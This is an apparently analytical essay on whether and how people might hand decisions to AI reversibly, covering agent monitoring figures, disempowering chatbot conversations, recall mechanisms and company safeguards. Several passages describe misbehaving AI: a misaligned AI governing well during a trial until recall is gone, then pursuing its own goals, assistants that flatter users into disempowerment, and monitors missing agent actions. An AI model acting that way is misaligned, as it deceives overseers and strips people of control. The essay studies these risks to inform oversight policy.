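The 26% is a rough measure. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged the level of automation. Copies of one model can share mistakes, so the second copy is a limited check on the first. The figure also doesn't show who makes the important choices. If AI leads 26 of every 100 research tasks, the decision about what to train next could be among those 26 or the other 74.

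The oversight figures have the same ambiguity as the housing office's. The live monitor examined over a billion decisions in August and blocked an estimated 21,000 of them. The agents may rarely try anything dangerous, or the monitor may miss most of what they try. Only one flagged transcript in 2,000 reaches a person, which is alarming unless the sorting is good. Planted violations would help settle the question if the agents and monitors couldn't recognise them as tests.

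Nobody could read a billion decisions, so any large use of agents would lead to low rates of human review, whatever the company's motives. The figures are a sign that practical control is weakening, but not that anyone at Anthropic wants this, and competition explains them at least as well.

Secrecy makes the trend harder to follow. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other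 AI developers".

That explanation is partly about the public good, if faster AI development is dangerous, and partly about protecting a lead. It doesn't suggest that the public is unfit to know. Anthropic also let METR publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended significantly on the removed evidence. A company hiding a plan for a handover would be unlikely to allow that. So the removal is weak evidence of a well-meant handover, though it leaves outsiders dependent on METR's judgement. METR notes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

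The treatment of dissent looks more reassuring. Jan Leike at Anthropic, and Dean Ball and Boaz Barak at OpenAI, have publicly rejected a handover and kept their jobs. But this is an easy test, since the heads of both companies also publicly reject a handover. A harder test would be how a company treats an employee who objects to a specific transfer of decisions to AI that has already happened.

Talk of inevitability, by contrast, is common. Mowshowitz quotes Teslo's remark to The New York Times that the people who create AI feel inevitability and helplessness, and that for the first time technology's stated goal is to reduce human agency. In *AI #197* (2026), he says that many people had recently said they opposed handing the future to AI, and that many had also recognised how strong the pressure towards it would be. Their opposition makes the talk look more like resignation than enthusiasm,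 but resigned people may not try very hard to keep the power to take back control.

### The reports Apollo wants

Companies currently publish this information voluntarily and irregularly, and each uses its own measures. If one company counts tasks and another counts hours saved, nobody can tell which has given up more control. Apollo wants the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence to set up a task force that would quickly write a common reporting standard. Companies would then report directly to government, or through the safety reports that existing and proposed laws require. The initial measures would focus on review and decision-making, the functions people most need to keep to notice and reverse mistakes.

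The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a similar framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

Such reports would make the loss of control easier to see, but they would reveal less about why it was happening unless companies also had to explain each transfer of control. A company might say that people make a decision badly, which would point to a well-meant handover, or that its rivals already leave the decision to AI, which would not. A standard limited to AI research would also miss a city or ministry that handed its own decisions to AI.

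### Private life

People can also hand over their own decisions, one conversation at a time. Sharma and McCain, who worked at Anthropic, and two colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models do the rating. One model discarded conversations with no bearing on the subject, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. The researchers looked for three ways in which a conversation might disempower someone:

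- It could distort the user's beliefs, as when the AI confirms a delusion about a government plot.
- The user could let the AI make moral judgements, such as whether a partner is a bad person.
- The user could leave personal decisions or actions to the AI, for example by sending a lover its messages word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and each of the other kinds appeared in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. But if people had 100 million such conversations a day, 76,000 of them would involve severely distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% of those about health or about society and culture, but less than 1% of those about software.

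These ratings measure the potential for harm, and signs of actual harm were less common. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them, and most of these users showed no regret. In another 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their values. Some who had sent messages written by the AI later said things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

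Sharma and colleagues also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. They also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, though that may be because different people were giving feedback.

High approval of a governing AI could therefore be misleading. People may approve because it serves them well, or because it agrees with them and spares them the effort of deciding. Training could make this worse, because companies train assistants partly with models that predict which answers people will prefer. The researchers found that one such model sometimes favoured the more disempowering answer. A developer who only wanted to please users could train an assistant that disempowers them without intending to.

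The study is still weak evidence of a handover. Patients defer to doctors without losing control of their lives, and the researchers say that deference isn't harmful in itself. A user who asks Claude what to text an ex-boyfriend can stop and ask her sister instead. The 1.5 million conversations also can't show whether people who had relied on an assistant for years could manage without it.

### What does the public want?

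Consent is missing if the people building AI expect it to govern and most other people don't want it to. A gap between the two groups is therefore a warning sign in its own right, and the way to measure it is to ask both the same question. Three surveys from before the 2026 debate show how much the wording matters:

| Survey | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Whether people favoured letting an AI make important decisions about running their country | About 25% of Europeans in favour |
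| IE University, 2021 | Whether people would cut the number of members of parliament and give those seats to an AI with access to their data | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | How big a role AI should play in decisions about how to govern the country | Roughly 60% of Americans chose no role at all |

European opinion probably didn't change that much in two years. The 2021 question was about giving some politicians' seats to an AI, and many people would welcome the removal of politicians whoever replaced them. The remaining members could also presumably outvote the AI. Opinion differed widely between countries, with about two-thirds of Spaniards in favour and about two-thirds of Britons against.

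All three questions left out whether people could take the power back, so none of them described a handover. In a better survey, half the respondents would answer whether an AI should have the final say over taxes, laws and war if voters could dismiss it at any time, and the other half would answer the same question about an AI that nobody could dismiss. The difference between the two results would show how much people value being able to dismiss the AI.

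Opposition to rule by AI extends across groups that disagree about much else. Trade unions, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the Institute for Family Studies and Progressive Democrats of America all support *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI. But organisations choose whether to sign, and their members may not share their leaders' views, so the declaration can't replace a poll of the public.

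The best-known figure for developers is Teslo's impression that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community holds some version of handoverism. It isn't directly comparable with Pew's 60%, because someone who wants AI to play a small role in government may still oppose a handover. The gap is probably real, since observers who disagree about much else describe the view as common among developers and unpopular elsewhere, but nobody knows how large it is.

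Such a gap between experts and the public can also be a false alarm. Engineers and the public have long disagreed about nuclear power, but in most democracies governments still decide whether to build reactors. The gap becomes serious when the people who favour a change can make it themselves and no procedure exists for asking everyone else. AI companies are closer to that position than nuclear engineers were, because they can transfer much of their own decision-making to AI without anyone's permission.

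### Which signs are visible now?

At the end of 2026, the evidence from Albania and the AI companies looks like this:

| Sign | Albania | AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| People rarely overrule the AI, or pay a high price for it | Unclear | Present: people review very little |
| Somebody abolishes the power of recall | Apparently absent | Absent on paper, largely untested in practice |
| The AI's scope outgrows its first justification | Present | Present: from doing work to reviewing and deciding |
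| People lose the skills to take the task back | No known measurement | No known measurement |
| Believers treat dissent as immoral or ignorant | No clear evidence | Little evidence, but no hard test |
| Leaders hide plans for the public's own good | No clear evidence | Secrecy present, mostly for other reasons |
| People call the outcome inevitable | No clear evidence | Present |
| Builders and the public disagree | No known measurement | Probable, but no matched survey |

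The signs that are present would look much the same if competition alone were causing them. Companies that race each other will let agents do more, review less of their work and tell themselves they have no choice. The most distinctive sign of a well-meant handover is a proposal to abolish the power of recall because people are better off without it. Such proposals have appeared in essays but not yet in a company's rules or a country's laws. The most worrying gap in the evidence is about lost skills, because the power of recall is of little use if nobody can do the work. A company could start to fill that gap by switching off one research team's agents for a week to see what its people can still do.

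## Which institutions could keep a well-meant handover reversible?

Misjudging a governing AI is a tolerable mistake if people can still get rid of it. Strictly speaking, an arrangement they can undo is a delegation, so they need institutions that stop a well-meant delegation from turning into a handover. Expiry dates, vetoes, appeals, spare machines and trained people all take money or time, and someone who is sure the AI is good may think they guard against a danger that doesn't exist.

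### What a way back is worth

Suppose keeping the present government is worth 0, and a permanent handover is worth +10 if the AI is as good as its supporters believe and −100 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that they are right, the handover's expected value is 10*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

For someone who is 95% confident, the expected value is 9.5 − 5, or +4.5, so the handover looks worthwhile. For someone who is 85% confident, it is 8.5 − 15, or −6.5. The break-even point is about 91%. Two careful people with the same values could easily fall on opposite sides of it, and nobody can measure confidence in an unprecedented form of government to within a few percentage points.

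Now replace the permanent handover with a trial. The trial catches a bad AI with probability *d*, and a bad AI that people catch costs them 20 instead of 100. At 85% confidence, the expected value is:

0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × [20*d* + 100(1 − *d*)] = −6.5 + 12*d*

This is positive once *d* exceeds about 0.54. If the trial catches nine bad AIs in ten, it is worth +4.3, almost as much as the 4.5 that the more confident person expected from a permanent handover. That person also gains from a trial, which at 95% confidence is worth 4.5 + 4*d*. Even if running the trial lowered its value by one point whatever the outcome, the confident person should still prefer it to a permanent handover if *d* were above 0.25.

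The share of bad AIs that the trial must catch, *d*, rises steeply with the size of the disaster. If an uncaught bad AI caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, the trial would have to catch more than 96% of bad AIs to be worth running at 85% confidence. A trial is therefore a sensible precaution against a mediocre or biased ruler, but a poor one against the extinction that Bensinger and colleagues expect from a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

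### Would a bad AI show itself in time?

Most of the disagreement is about *d*. A trial will probably expose an AI that forecasts badly or favours its makers, because its mistakes recur. A capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that it was on trial, govern well until people gave up the power to remove it, and then pursue its own goals. Suppose a trial catches 90% of the first kind and 10% of the second. Then *d* exceeds 0.54 only if more than 55% of bad AIs are of the first kind, and that share will probably shrink as AI becomes more capable.

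*Flying blind into the AI age* (Osborne and Barez, 2026) calls urgently for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI. Without them, any figure for *d* is mostly a guess.

An AI might govern well during a trial only because it is waiting for voters to lose the power to recall it. Voters could guard against this by making the trial permanent. The AI would then have to keep governing well to avoid recall, and people would get most of the benefit whatever its hidden goals are. This protection works best while the AI's abilities or powers are limited, because it fails once the AI can disable the recall by itself, as a superintelligence in charge of the police and the payment systems might be able to do.

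Catching a bad AI also requires the ability to act once somebody notices it. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control to AI one delegation at a time, rather than AI taking it, because nobody in them is in a position to refuse. On his definition, an organisation has control only if somebody can spot that something has gone badly wrong, contest the decision behind it, halt the system and undo what it did. That person must also face consequences for staying silent. If the four steps succeed or fail independently, each has to work about 86% of the time for *d* to reach 0.54. At 80% each, *d* is only 0.41. A city with an excellent monitoring team but no procedure for acting on its reports has a *d* close to zero.

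### Lessons from emergency powers

Governments have long experience of granting sweeping powers for a good reason and then trying to take them back. About nine in ten national constitutions contain rules for a state of emergency, which usually let the executive act faster and with fewer checks. In *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt compared natural disasters across countries, allowing for the severity of each. They found that more people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, which was the opposite of what they had expected. They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare.

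The paper's preferred explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. The comparison can't rule out other explanations, since countries that write strong emergency powers into their constitutions may also differ in ways that make disasters deadlier. But it counts against the assumption that a ruler with fewer constraints will at least save more lives. That assumption is also the most appealing argument for giving an AI the final say.

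Time limits have a mixed record, and much depends on who has to act when they expire. Under an American law of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over the Iranian hostage crisis in November 1979, and presidents of both parties were still renewing it more than four decades later. Congress could at first end an emergency by a vote of both houses. The Supreme Court ruled that method unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution, and the House fell short of the two-thirds majority needed to override him.

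France requires its parliament to approve any state of emergency longer than twelve days. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, parliament extended the emergency six times, for almost two years, and then wrote several of the powers into ordinary law. Its members could have refused each time. But letting the powers lapse would have exposed them to blame for the next attack, and renewing them carried no such risk. A council deciding whether to dismiss a successful AI would face similar pressure, because it would be blamed for anything that went wrong after the dismissal.

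An outside check worked much faster in South Korea. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law late on 3 December 2024. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the National Assembly demands it. Legislators climbed fences to get past the police and soldiers around the building and voted 190 to 0 within three hours to demand its end. Yoon gave way about six hours after his declaration. The legislators needed only a simple majority, they could meet without his permission, and the soldiers were reluctant to use force. An AI that commanded its own machines might not be reluctant, which is a reason to keep the police and the army out of any handover to AI.

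These cases suggest several rules for the city and its budget:

- The AI's authority should end on a fixed date unless a newly elected council votes to renew it, so that doing nothing returns the power to people.
- A simple majority should be able to end it early, without the agreement of the AI, its maker or the mayor.
- Someone other than the AI should present the evidence for renewal.
- The payment system should obey the council's instructions if they conflict with the AI's.

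The council would also need someone other than the AI who could write a workable budget for when the AI's authority ends. Otherwise, its members will keep renewing that authority on request, much as French politicians did. Even with a well-designed veto, some decisions would be unsuitable for an AI, since Paul Tucker's tests would still leave choices about who gains and who loses to elected politicians.

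### Rights of appeal and review

A council's veto does little for a family that the AI has refused a flat, but European law gives individuals some protection of their own. Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, people can still have a human review the decision, give their side and contest the result. In the third, the authorising law must provide suitable safeguards.

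An organisation can't always avoid the rule on automated decisions by putting an employee between the machine and the customer. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay loans, was itself making an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on its score. By the same reasoning, a housing officer who approves whatever the AI recommends would hardly count as a human decision-maker.

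The third exception is the weak point in a well-meant handover, because if a parliament were convinced that an AI allocated flats more fairly than officials did, it could authorise the AI by law. EU legislators could also change the article itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it in a way that would make some automated decisions easier to justify.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, resist the tendency to trust it too much, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, welfare and policing, and to August 2028 for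 AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An AI that wrote a city's budget would probably not be classed as high-risk, and the Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

Human review may also protect people less than intended. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require it. He concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they follow bad advice from algorithms, overrule good advice and struggle to tell the two apart. He adds that a nominal reviewer can make a faulty system look acceptable and take the blame when it fails. Green would require an agency to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate and that people can oversee it effectively, and then to submit that case to democratic review.

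Even imperfect appeals can help raise *d*, because they bring in evidence that the AI's operators didn't choose. England's regulator withdrew its calculated A-level grades within days, partly because so many pupils could show what was wrong with theirs. If 500 families appealed against the housing AI's decisions in a year and reviewers upheld 200 of the appeals, the council would learn of wrong decisions that it couldn't have identified from averages. For this to work, the reviewers need time and access to the file, and they can't have a target for how many decisions to confirm.

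### Spare machines and spare people

Several AIs can protect people by checking each other's answers and by being able to replace each other. Checking is weaker protection than it looks, because similar models share many mistakes. Engineers faced the same problem with the space shuttle, which carried four computers running identical software and a fifth running a program from a different company, in case all four had the same bug. But programs written separately don't always fail independently. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of one program without consulting each other. Over a million tests, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

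One AI can replace another even if both make similar mistakes. If a second supplier's system can take over the budget tomorrow, the council can dismiss the first supplier without going back to paper, and the first supplier knows it. The second system has to run on separate computers, belong to a different owner and practise on real data, all of which costs money even in years when nothing goes wrong. Having a second system protects the council only from losing a particular AI, and even with two excellent systems the city could still become unable to do without AI altogether.

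In Parekh's description of the "Parliament of Angels", one of Alexander's five forms of handover, every person would have an AI representative that voted as that person would after studying each issue for thousands of hours. Parekh thinks this would keep people in charge, and it would if they could correct or replace their representatives. But if all eight billion representatives were built on one company's model, a single update could change all their votes.

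People can also lose skills within months. A Polish study published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 followed 19 experienced doctors at four clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In the three months before the AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study compared different patients, so something else may explain part of the fall.

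Institutions can deliberately preserve a skill that technology has replaced. The US Naval Academy dropped navigation by the stars from its courses in 2006 and brought it back in 2015, partly out of concern that an enemy might disable GPS. Teaching officers a method that hardly changes is cheap. Keeping forty people who could write a city budget without AI costs far more, and they would need regular drills to stay proficient. A company facing competition would be tempted to cut such jobs first. Lawmakers could remove that temptation by requiring every firm in an industry to keep enough skilled staff, as aviation regulators do when they make pilots practise for failures most will never face.

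### What the developers have promised

AI companies have written some of these concerns into the documents they use to train and govern their systems. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), which opened OpenAI's new policy blog in August 2026, raises James Madison's question about whether "parchment barriers" are enough to restrain power. Madison thought they were not, and wanted rival institutions with the means and motive to resist each other. It is also useful to ask whether any institution has the means and motive to hold an AI company to its promises.

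Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its model Claude says that giving AIs high-stakes power that people might in practice be unable to take back deserves extreme caution. The company wants to avoid such decisions for now wherever possible. It expects to let AIs do more on their own as trust grows, but treats irrevocable power as a much larger step. This distinction is close to the one between delegation and handover. But "for now" leaves the larger step open, and Anthropic doesn't specify what evidence would justify taking it or who should decide.

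Anthropic also asks Claude to distrust its own reasoning if it becomes persuaded that helping a person or group gain outsized power would be good, and to treat this as a sign that someone may have manipulated it. The rule applies however noble the argument sounds, so it addresses good intentions more directly than most safeguards do. But it only guards against the AI being persuaded, and an engineer who has convinced himself that a handover is right could still change the AI's training.

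Under the constitution, Claude should also judge whether power is legitimate by considering whether people are gaining it through a fair process, whether it remains accountable and can later be undone, and whether it is open or concealed. A referendum that permanently gave an AI the final say could be fair and open but fail on accountability. Claude would have to weigh all three considerations, and might reasonably hesitate to refuse something that most voters had chosen.

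OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, commits the company to the principle that humanity should control how people use AI and how developers shape its behaviour. It also bars the models from pursuing certain goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown or acquiring computing power. Other OpenAI statements are vaguer. *Built for broad benefit* calls for powerful systems to stay subject to human control and for power to be widely spread. *How we think about safety and alignment* lists "human control" as a principle, but explains it as working on AI that "elevates humanity and promotes democratic ideals", which a benevolent AI ruler might also claim to do.

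In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it expects to revise its operating principles and promises to be open about when, how and why. It can also imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment of its users against other goods. A company that decides when people should have less power for their own good is practising paternalism, even if it publishes its reasons, and even though it may be right that such periods will come.

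Anthropic's other safeguard is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to keep the company to its mission. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the trust elects a majority of the company's board and that its trustees may not directly own company stock. The seven co-founders' company holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The trust's power has no end date, but it can be amended. When Anthropic first described the trust in 2023, it said a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

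| Safeguard | What it protects | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Claude's caution about irrevocable power | Anthropic |
| Model Spec | Human control over OpenAI's models | OpenAI |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The independence of Anthropic's board | Stockholders, on the 2023 terms, by a large majority |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person's right to contest automated decisions | EU legislators |
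| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to overrule high-risk systems | EU legislators |

The companies can change the first two by themselves, so these bind an AI much more firmly than they bind its maker. The trust comes closer to what Madison wanted, because the trustees have a power of their own and no shares to protect, but it was designed to resist commercial pressure. Trustees chosen for their devotion to humanity's long-term benefit would be well placed to stop a board that put profit first, but they might agree with one that wanted to hand over control for idealistic reasons. Even a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may be unable to make the dismissal last, as OpenAI's directors discovered in 2023.

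### "The Plan is No Plan"

Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but he thinks most other opponents are fooling themselves. In his view, every alternative he has seen either involves something worse or is too unstable to last. He writes that company leaders talk vaguely about democracy and hope that somebody, perhaps a wiser AI, will work out the details, an approach he calls "The Plan is No Plan". In *AI #197* he adds that it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if people can't think of a good plan even for an aligned one.

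Most of the safeguards above look unstable against a superintelligence. A council can use its veto well only if it understands roughly what it is vetoing. A country that stops to check every decision may fall behind one that doesn't, and each year without a disaster makes the checks look more wasteful. A treaty binding all the competitors would help, but each would have a reason to cheat.

But Mowshowitz's charge concerns what happens after someone builds a superintelligence. It has less force against arrangements for the AI that cities, ministries and companies use before then, and those arrangements would determine whether people still had the skills and legal powers to refuse the next step. Instability is also a matter of degree. A system of checks that lasted twenty years before failing would give people that long to learn whether they could trust the AI. A handover might be far more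 stable, but if the AI turned out to be bad, that stability would make the mistake much harder to undo.

Boaz Barak, the OpenAI computer scientist, has proposed one of the more definite alternatives, in which aligned AIs monitor and contain misaligned ones. He assumes that some AIs will be misaligned, which his plan can tolerate as long as they never become capable enough, relative to everyone else's defences, to endanger the world. A comment under *Six thoughts on AI safety* makes the same assumption explicit: in a world where most AIs are aligned and a few are not, some detection will always be necessary.

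The plan depends on defenders being ready before misaligned AIs catch up. Suppose misaligned AIs reach each new level of ability a year after the aligned ones, and defenders need eight months from first seeing a new kind of attack to protect hospitals, banks and power stations against it. The defenders then have four months to spare. If progress doubles in speed, the misaligned AIs may be only six months behind. The defenders can write their repairs faster too, but hospitals still have to install them. If installation keeps the total at eight months, everyone is exposed for two months at each new level of ability.

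Barak himself says that people would quickly lose control on the current path. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that more capable models had become better aligned on several measures, but not enough to match the higher stakes, so his plan needs the cap on progress that he doesn't know how to set. Mowshowitz calls Barak's post excellent for its type and takes this gap as proof of his own point.

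The plan also leaves open who would check the AIs that monitor other AIs. People can read only a tiny fraction of what AI agents do, so they would mostly be relying on one set of AIs to monitor another. People would still be delegating control rather than giving it up, as long as they could replace the monitors, and the arrangement is safer if the monitors come from several companies. Barak's proposal is best understood as a description of what staying in control would require, and it is more specific about this than anything the company leaders have offered.

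### Buying time

Slowing down would help with most of these problems. It would give researchers more time to develop tests, courts and legislatures more time to write rules, and defenders more time to repair the flaws AI finds. In the worked example, suppose a delay forfeits one point of benefits but raises *d* from 0.5 to 0.7. The trial's value at 85% confidence rises from −0.5 to +1.9, or +0.9 after subtracting the lost benefits. The delay would not be worthwhile if the lost benefits exceeded 2.4 points, so someone who expects AI to cure cancer next year has a serious argument against it.

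Some people want to go much further and prevent superintelligence from being built. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre (2025) denies that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and proposes ways for governments to prevent it. Bensinger and colleagues likewise think a sufficiently aggressive policy could avert catastrophe. If either policy worked, there would be no superintelligence, and so no need to make a handover to one reversible.

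The companies propose milder limits. OpenAI wants laboratories to agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, with limits that loosen as safety methods improve. It also wants them to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each threshold. Its reason is that even perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it is far beyond our understanding (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This is a better argument for limits than the usual one about rogue machines because it applies to aligned AI.

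Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education writer Stephen Downes called OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could show how capable a model is, but not how much authority people have given it. A city could hand control of its budget to a model well below any threshold.

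Even small steps put a laboratory at a disadvantage against its competitors. OpenAI says its pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that laboratories can't deal with the risks alone, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*. Governments may not help soon. Parekh reports that Donald Trump told the United Nations that month that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. Parekh also warns that rules written by a few laboratories and a few regulators tend to keep power with those few, so a badly designed limit could prevent rule by AI but leave a small group of people in control.

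Companies have nevertheless taken some steps alone. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment, and will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Whether 14 days is enough depends on how long a proper check takes. If a company finishes a model every six weeks but needs ten weeks to check each one, and checks them one at a time, it will be more than three models behind after a year.

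McKee proposes that companies publish how long they take to build and how long they take to check. He also wants a named person to answer for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents follow, and a supervisor with the authority to stop the system. He examined fifty older accountability mechanisms and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. A laboratory could publish both figures next month without asking its rivals, and outsiders could then see whether the gap between building and checking time was growing.
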